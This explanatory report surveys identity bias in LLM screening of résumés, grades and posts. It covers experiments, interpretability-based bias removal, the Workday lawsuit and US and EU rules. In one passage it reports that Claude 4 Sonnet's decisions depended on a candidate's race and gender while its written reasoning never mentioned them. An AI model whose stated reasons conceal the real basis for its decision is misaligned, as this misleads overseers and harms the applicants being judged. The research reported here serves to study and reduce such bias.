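The models could identify ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, scoring at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from languages alone. It needed other details to infer gender, scoring 0.47 with only languages, 0.77 once activities were added, 0.86 with volunteer work and 0.98 with hobbies. An employer can remove hobbies with little loss, but languages are often a qualification.

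These details also affected the results. Across 18 models, the résumés suggesting Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women ranked near the bottom. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the best and worst of the eight groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points in how often they reached the top score for a job. Part of that gap is noise, as in any comparison of the highest and lowest of several groups, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models.

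In this separate scoring, the male versions also ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups, whereas most recent tests with names found a preference for women. When the models compared each version with a résumé that had none of these details, men did better among the Chinese and Caucasian versions, and women among the Malay and Indian ones. The activities may explain the advantage for men in scoring, because a robotics club can suggest technical skill in a way that baking does not. But skill can't easily explain the ethnic differences. When the stated languages were the only difference, and the job required none of them, the Chinese version won most often in all four models, although Mandarin may still be useful in a Singapore office. Removing names could therefore take away an advantage for women and leave in place details that favour men, at least in scoring.

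Names also have to be removed before a model writes the text, because its wording can reveal gender even after the name is deleted. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program that looked only at which words occurred could still identify whether the original name was male or female 83 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against 50 percent for guessing. It could barely distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

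The main clue to gender was *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), a gender-neutral word that the models tended to use in résumés for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered equivalent, and Gemini used *Profi*. The experiment doesn't show that a screening model would react to this difference. But an employer or applicant who uses a model to write or summarise a résumé can easily prevent it by leaving out the name at that stage instead of deleting it afterwards.

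Removing identity information also has limits outside hiring. A model may recognise a well-known paper without its title page, and a moderation system that has no information about the speaker can mistake a reclaimed slur for an insult.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, since it takes only a few lines in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in the most detail, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white men or women, and had each model decide whether to interview the candidate.

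Every prompt included one of four instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal consequences and explicitly prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest set out principles of fair hiring and warned that a model might favour one group out of good intentions.

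With a simple prompt, the four open models had racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

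Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gaps reached 12 points, and with some individual instructions gaps reached up to 15. Wherever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This happened with details from Meta, General Motors and Palantir. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the bias, but the gaps were about as large without them.

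The racial gap found with Meta's details in the prompt disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It returned when the prompt also included an instruction to interview only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent.

Karvonen and Marks consider these interactions unpredictable, but the models' acceptance rates may partly explain them. The four open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates with the simple prompt, and between 40 and 83 percent with the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone makes few borderline decisions that a name could change. The instructions may therefore have seemed effective in the simple test partly because there was little bias to prevent.

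A large gap remained in this experiment even though every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would have been without one. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested five models with and without an instruction, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. With the instruction, the advantage for women fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate the advantage. The researchers tested only one wording.

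Assigning the model a fair-minded role also gives mixed results. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the role of senior HR expert significantly narrowed the gap between men and women in seven of 15 combinations of model and instruction, and widened it in two. These changes ranged from $250 to about $1,000. The role had a larger effect on the overall level of pay, shifting the average estimate by 3.6 to 9.4 percent in four of the five models. An employer that adds such a role to its prompt could change its salary offers considerably without making them fairer.

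Instructions have the same weakness in grading, where two models took off points for an essay's style after being told not to.

### Colleges and written reasons

Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue that remains when names are removed. They added a line to anonymous résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white, in the same regions and of broadly similar standing. When the prompt included details about Meta, the open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, despite the instructions against bias.

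In the tests with significant gaps, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. Its decision depended on the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

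One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. Claude accepted the candidate when the résumé had the name Tamika Williams and "she/her", because the "core IT skills are transferable". It rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, with "he/him", partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Claude noted the military background and the résumé's unpolished format both times, but weighed them differently. The two versions differ in both race and gender, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

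Requiring an explanation doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Tan and colleagues tested models on their Singapore résumés with and without asking for two or three sentences of reasons before the decision. When the models had to give reasons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points in separate scoring, and from 6.5 to 7.2 in direct comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern. Explanations may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding a misread date.

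### Editing the model's internal activity

An instruction leaves the information about race and gender inside the model. Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralise the information itself. As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Many concepts correspond to a *direction*, a particular pattern in those numbers that becomes stronger or weaker with the concept. The method finds the directions for race and gender and moves every input to a neutral point along them. In each layer, it works as follows:

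1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the internal numbers for each group. Call the two averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, then rescale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find each group's average position along this direction and take the midpoint: *b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*).
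4. When the model reads a real application, move the list of numbers for every token, *v*, to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

The product *v* · *u* is the token's position along the direction. Suppose the two groups have average positions of 1 and 3 (invented figures), so the midpoint is 2. A token at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and a token at 1.5 moves up by 0.5. Both end at 2, with no change in any perpendicular direction. The researchers made one such correction for race and one for gender.

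Setting the position to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers, so the tokens were moved to the midpoint instead.

The correction worked on the résumés even though the directions were found using short, artificial scenarios quite unlike them. Across four open models and the realistic prompts, the remaining gap was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The correction also shrank the gap between colleges, although the race direction came from other texts. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to race and not just to some other difference between the colleges.

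The correction has side effects, which the table shows before and after editing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
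| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of general ability is negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma 3 12B. That model's acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 percentage points with the realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in that setting mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups raises the overall rate by at most 6 points, and closing both a racial and a gender gap of that size raises it by at most 12. The editing therefore seems to have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient overall. An employer using it would have to check how many candidates pass, as well as whether the groups pass at equal rates.

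Only the developer, or an organisation that runs an open model on its own computers, can use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer that sends applications to GPT or Claude over the internet can't use it. Karvonen and Marks couldn't either, so they edited only the open models. The correction also covers only the identities that someone has found a direction for, here Black or white and male or female.

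It is unclear how well the method carries over to new models and prompts. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) used a related method to remove race information from two smaller models, but that it cut the bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

Equal decisions also don't prove that a model has lost its information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied models that approved mortgages at equal rates for Black and white names. In some tests, they reversed nearly all the decisions by adding an amplified version of the model's internal difference between the names. They amplified it at least fivefold, so an ordinary name would not have this effect. But changing the prompt or training the model further might bring the bias back, so a system that has passed a test needs to be tested again after either change.

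### What the developer's training does

Developers also try to reduce bias in post-training. Gao and colleagues suspected that this training had replaced a preference for white and male names with the opposite preference, but they compared only finished models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. The candidate profiles covered 177 occupations and stated gender, race and disability.

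Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Across the 20 post-trained models in the study, women were 13 percent more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8 percent more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6 percent less likely than those without a disability.

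The multiples overstate the change, because before post-training the models barely distinguished between good and bad candidates and no detail had much effect. Post-training also raised the weight they gave to qualifications, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to qualifications, the preference for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, while the penalty for disability shrank. All three effects remained after training, so an employer can't assume that a developer's safety training has removed them.

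The training material may explain why disability fared worst. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Examples about how a group is seen or treated were 22 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 33 percent rarer than for race. This gap fits the results but doesn't show that adding more examples would remove the penalty.

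### Rubrics, double runs and second models

A fixed rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrower ones. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested such a rubric on two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models rated 572 CVs on seven criteria, including required skills, experience and education, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers then added a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

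The average score never differed by more than 0.33 points between a group and its reference group, and none of the differences was significant. The rubric may not be the reason, because the researchers did not test the same models without it. The models might show equally small differences when they give a single overall score.

The rubric also didn't make the models consistent. When the researchers reran unchanged CVs, an average of 18 percent of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's usual five-person shortlists dropped out, as did 30 percent of those on GPT-6 Luna's. This variation could hide a small bias, and it is unfair in itself because a candidate's chances depend partly on luck. Averaging four runs would cut the random variation in a score by about half, but it wouldn't remove any steady bias.

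A double run means asking the same question with and without naming the text's source. The University of Zurich release about the experiment with authors described as Chinese recommends this but reports no test of it. A double run can detect bias but not fix it. If the author's identity is irrelevant, the answer given without it is the one to use, and the other serves only for monitoring.

Comparing a single pair of runs is also a weak check on an individual decision. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so two runs will often differ by 5 points or more even when the CV is unchanged.

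The release also suggests checking the results with a second model, but again reports no test. This works best when the models have different biases, but their biases are often similar. All four models in the Zurich experiment agreed less with statements from authors described as Chinese. The models tested by Karvonen and Marks all favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt was realistic. Two models may agree because they share a bias, so agreement is weak evidence of fairness. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies a decision that may be close enough for a name to change it.

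## From the model's output to the person affected: cut-offs, human checks and legal duties

A model's score affects people only when someone uses it to make a decision. An employer may interview only the applicants with the highest scores, and a university may admit only those above a certain mark. The effect of a small difference in scores depends largely on how strict the cut-off is.

### Small differences and strict cut-offs

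Suppose a model scores two equally qualified groups of applicants of the same size. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but an identity cue lowers one group's average by 0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points on a 100-point scale, that is one point. The employer then selects everyone above the same cut-off.

| Share selected overall | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
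|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| One in ten | 10.9% | 9.1% | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| One in a hundred | 1.13% | 0.87% | 0.3 | 0.77 |

As the cut-off gets stricter, the gap shrinks but the impact ratio falls. The ratio falls because a bell curve drops steeply far above its average, so a small shift to the left removes a large share of the people beyond the cut-off. It drops below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, when the employer selects fewer than about one applicant in 30. The same model could pass the rule at a supermarket that interviews half its applicants but fail it at a bank that interviews one in a hundred.

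Fewer people lose out when the employer selects a smaller share of applicants, even though the ratio is lower. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the lower-scoring group loses about 200 places because of the penalty when the employer selects half, 88 when it selects a tenth and 13 when it selects one in a hundred.

The losses also multiply when a hiring process has several steps. If three steps each apply a new penalty to the same group, with an impact ratio of 0.92 at each step, the ratio for the whole process is 0.78.

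Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection either. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but the second group's scores are spread 5 percent more widely. A cut-off at the average selects half of each group, but a cut-off that selects 1 percent of the first group selects about 1.3 percent of the second, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75. An employer that interviews only a few top scorers should test the model at its real cut-off as well as comparing averages.

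### Many employers, one model

A rejected applicant can try another employer, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same model. Suppose ten employers each interview one applicant in ten, with the small penalty from the table. If their decisions are otherwise independent, 68 percent of the higher-scoring group and 62 percent of the lower-scoring group get at least one interview, a ratio of 0.90. If all ten use identical scores for similar jobs, they all choose the same people. Only 10.9 percent and 9.1 percent then get an interview, and the ratio falls to 0.84.

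The employers offer the same number of interviews in both cases, but when they share a model, about nine in ten applicants get none. The shared model's bias also always penalizes the same group, whereas separate models might have opposite biases.

More than 11,500 organisations use staff-management and recruitment software from a single supplier, Workday, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites filings that put the number of applications rejected through the software at about 1.1 billion. That number doesn't show how many applications an AI feature scored, because each customer decides which features to switch on. For the same reason, two employers that use Workday may not score applicants in the same way.

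An audit that combines a supplier's results across employers can also hide problems at individual employers. Sellers mentions Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups. For example, a tool might select 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for care jobs. If each group's applicants are split equally between the two types of job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 25 percent.

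### What people do with a biased recommendation

Employers often have a person review the model's output, but survey figures vary on how common this is. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. In another survey, cited by Sellers, half of employers said their tools reject "up to 50%" of applications before a person sees them, though "up to 50%" could mean very few.

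Wilson and colleagues tested whether such a review corrects a biased recommendation. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited online in the US. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the decisions of anyone who chose him.

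Each participant first chose without any recommendations, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers made up the recommendations but presented them as coming from an AI. They based the moderate bias on how often three real embedding models preferred white candidates, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

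The table compares how often the recommendations favoured white candidates with how often participants chose two white candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
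| Moderately anti-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely anti-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only a little of the severe bias. When recommendations for high-status jobs moderately favored white candidates, participants selected 87.5 percent of the qualified white candidates and 62.5 percent of the other qualified candidates, an impact ratio of 0.71. When the bias was severe, the ratio was 0.58.

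The researchers conclude that people treated the groups equally when they had no AI recommendations. This fits the results for high-status jobs well. The conclusion is less certain for low-status jobs, where participants chose mostly white candidates only 41 percent of the time, although the difference from the neutral condition was not statistically significant.

The experiment's design probably made people more willing to follow the recommendations. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The results show that a human check may not correct bias in close decisions, where identity cues matter most. The experiment did not test whether people would accept an obviously bad recommendation.

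Distrust of the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who considered the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the recommendations were severely anti-white. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. These analyses were exploratory and used small subgroups, and the participants were not a sample of professional recruiters. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, said in a news release that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" (University of Washington, 2025).

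The researchers had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing. This test measures how quickly people connect a racial group with an idea, here high or low status. Taking it first was associated with a 13-point increase in choices that went against stereotypes. The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. Such a test may help a little, but the evidence for using it as a safeguard is weak.

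No similar experiment seems to exist for reviewing, grading or moderation. Some AAAI committee members said an AI review had changed their evaluation, but that doesn't show whether they adopted any identity bias in it. A teacher who grades an essay before seeing the model's score has an independent judgement to compare with it. Wilson and colleagues did not test the effect of judging first, because their participants always saw the recommendations together with the résumés.

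Human reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can remove a weak candidate but won't see a strong one whom the model ranked too low. A moderator who reviews only flagged posts can restore a harmless one but won't find abuse that the system missed. Reviewing a random sample of rejected applications or unflagged posts would help, although bias is hard to recognise in a single case.

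### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is a major test of whether American law holds a software supplier responsible for biased screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to HR Dive, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools and been rejected for all of them. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that they were automated.

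On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss parts of the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four main decisions:

- California's employment discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday can also be directly liable for its own conduct.
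- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies, such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans cannot proceed, because the plaintiffs did not get permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs cannot add the theory that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring.

The court ruled on which claims can continue without deciding whether they are true. Workday denies them all, and says in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies, because a tool could treat an unbroken work history as a qualification and still disadvantage people who have been ill.

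In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

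Those are also only arguments, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to prove such a claim. An applicant doesn't know whether a model produced a score or what the score was, and can't run a paired test on the employer's system. The supplier can run one, but may not have to share the results. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

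### Who has to test, explain or reconsider

The table shows the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule and use | Bias testing | Information for the person | Human review | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144: hiring | Yearly independent audit | Advance notice | None | July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773: employment | None, but discriminatory effects are illegal | Notice | None | January 2026 |
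| Colorado SB 26-189: hiring, education and other fields | None | Notice, then an explanation after an adverse outcome | On request | January 2027 |
| California privacy rules: hiring, education and other fields | Useful for the hiring exception | Notice, then details on request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: hiring and grading | Checks for bias in data | Notice | Human oversight | December 2027 |
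| EU Digital Services Act: moderation | Risk assessment by the largest platforms | Reasons for each restriction | Appeal not decided by software alone | February 2024 |

Local Law 144 is the only rule in the table that requires a regular outside audit of hiring tools. Employers have to publish impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can avoid the audit by giving the score little formal weight. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day and mentions the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement.

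Illinois law addresses proxies more directly. AI Law Tracker lists HB 3773, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, as in force since January 1, 2026. The amendment prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

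Colorado has replaced its 2024 law, which never took effect, with a weaker one. The 2024 law would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes the replacement as mainly about notice and disclosure. If a tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has to describe the tool's role in plain language, within 30 days according to BillTrack50. The person can ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

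These rights may not help much with identity-triggered bias. The applicant's data can be accurate, since the name is theirs, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that scores and opinions are not open to correction. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that the law also excludes tools that only summarise, translate, draft or route material for human review. A recruiter who reads only a model's summaries may therefore reject applicants because of differences in the summaries' wording without triggering any of these rights.

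Enforcement may be limited too. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants more time for businesses to comply. An employer that never tested its model could discriminate without intending to, so this focus would leave out many likely cases.

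California's privacy rules depend more heavily on whether a person takes part in the decision. They apply to larger businesses, and cover only tools that make significant decisions without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer could meet all three conditions with recruiters who still follow the model nearly every time, as the people in the Washington experiment did.

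Businesses that the rules cover must offer an opt-out or a human appeal. There is an exception for tools used only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, if the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception has a good reason to test for bias. California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, provide another reason, because they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

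The EU AI Act classes hiring and grading systems as high-risk, including software that sorts CVs and systems that score exams (European Commission, *AI Act*). The rules for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but a later regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had been published by then. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed. The oversight rules mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Making reviewers aware of this bias is sensible, but the Washington results suggest that it won't be enough.

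### The retreat from disparate impact in US federal policy

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another. Disparate impact can be illegal without proof of intent, so it seems well suited to cases involving software.

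The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes how Executive Order 14281 directed agencies in 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott.

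In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. It proposes to presume that selection procedures are related to the job. An employer would then be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness", Mondaq reports. Former agency leaders object that decades of Supreme Court decisions support the existing approach, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

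The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that the agency had not issued one at the time of the article. Withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

These changes affect government enforcement more than private lawsuits. Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provision, state laws remain in force, and courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's opinion. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed applicants' disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law.

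The law firm Ogletree points out that statistics on unequal outcomes can still matter in cases about intentional discrimination. A paired test may be particularly relevant because it shows that the model treated two otherwise identical applicants differently. Courts have not settled how the idea of intent applies to a model. The law also protects white and male applicants, so an employer whose model favours Black or female names has an unfair process and a legal risk.

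### Grades, posts, papers and news

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so it clearly covers a model that scores exams. It is less clear whether the category includes a tool that only comments on drafts, although those comments can also vary with a student's identity. The Colorado and California rules cover access to education, which includes admissions more clearly than an ordinary essay grade.

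The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms that remove or restrict a post to give the user specific reasons and disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. Most platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide them. People who reported a post that stayed up can complain too, so the process can correct missed abuse as well as mistaken removals. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

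Individual appeals are still a poor way to find a false-positive gap, because each user sees only their own removed post and some never appeal. Platforms have to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest ones must break these down by official EU language. They don't have to break them down by dialect or by the group a post mentions, so a system could make mistakes twice as often on posts about gay people as on other posts without this showing in the published figures.

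Journals and newsrooms don't seem to have a comparable duty. Neither peer review nor news editing is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the American rules described above don't cover a paper's rejection or the wording of a headline. Conferences such as ICML set their own limits on reviewers' use of models, and an author who suspects bias usually has to rely on the journal or conference's appeal process.

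The closest legal duty for newsrooms is disclosure. The EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Many newsrooms will meet both conditions. Someone portrayed unfairly in a headline can ask for a correction or, in serious cases, sue for defamation, but neither remedy requires the newsroom to test its model for bias.
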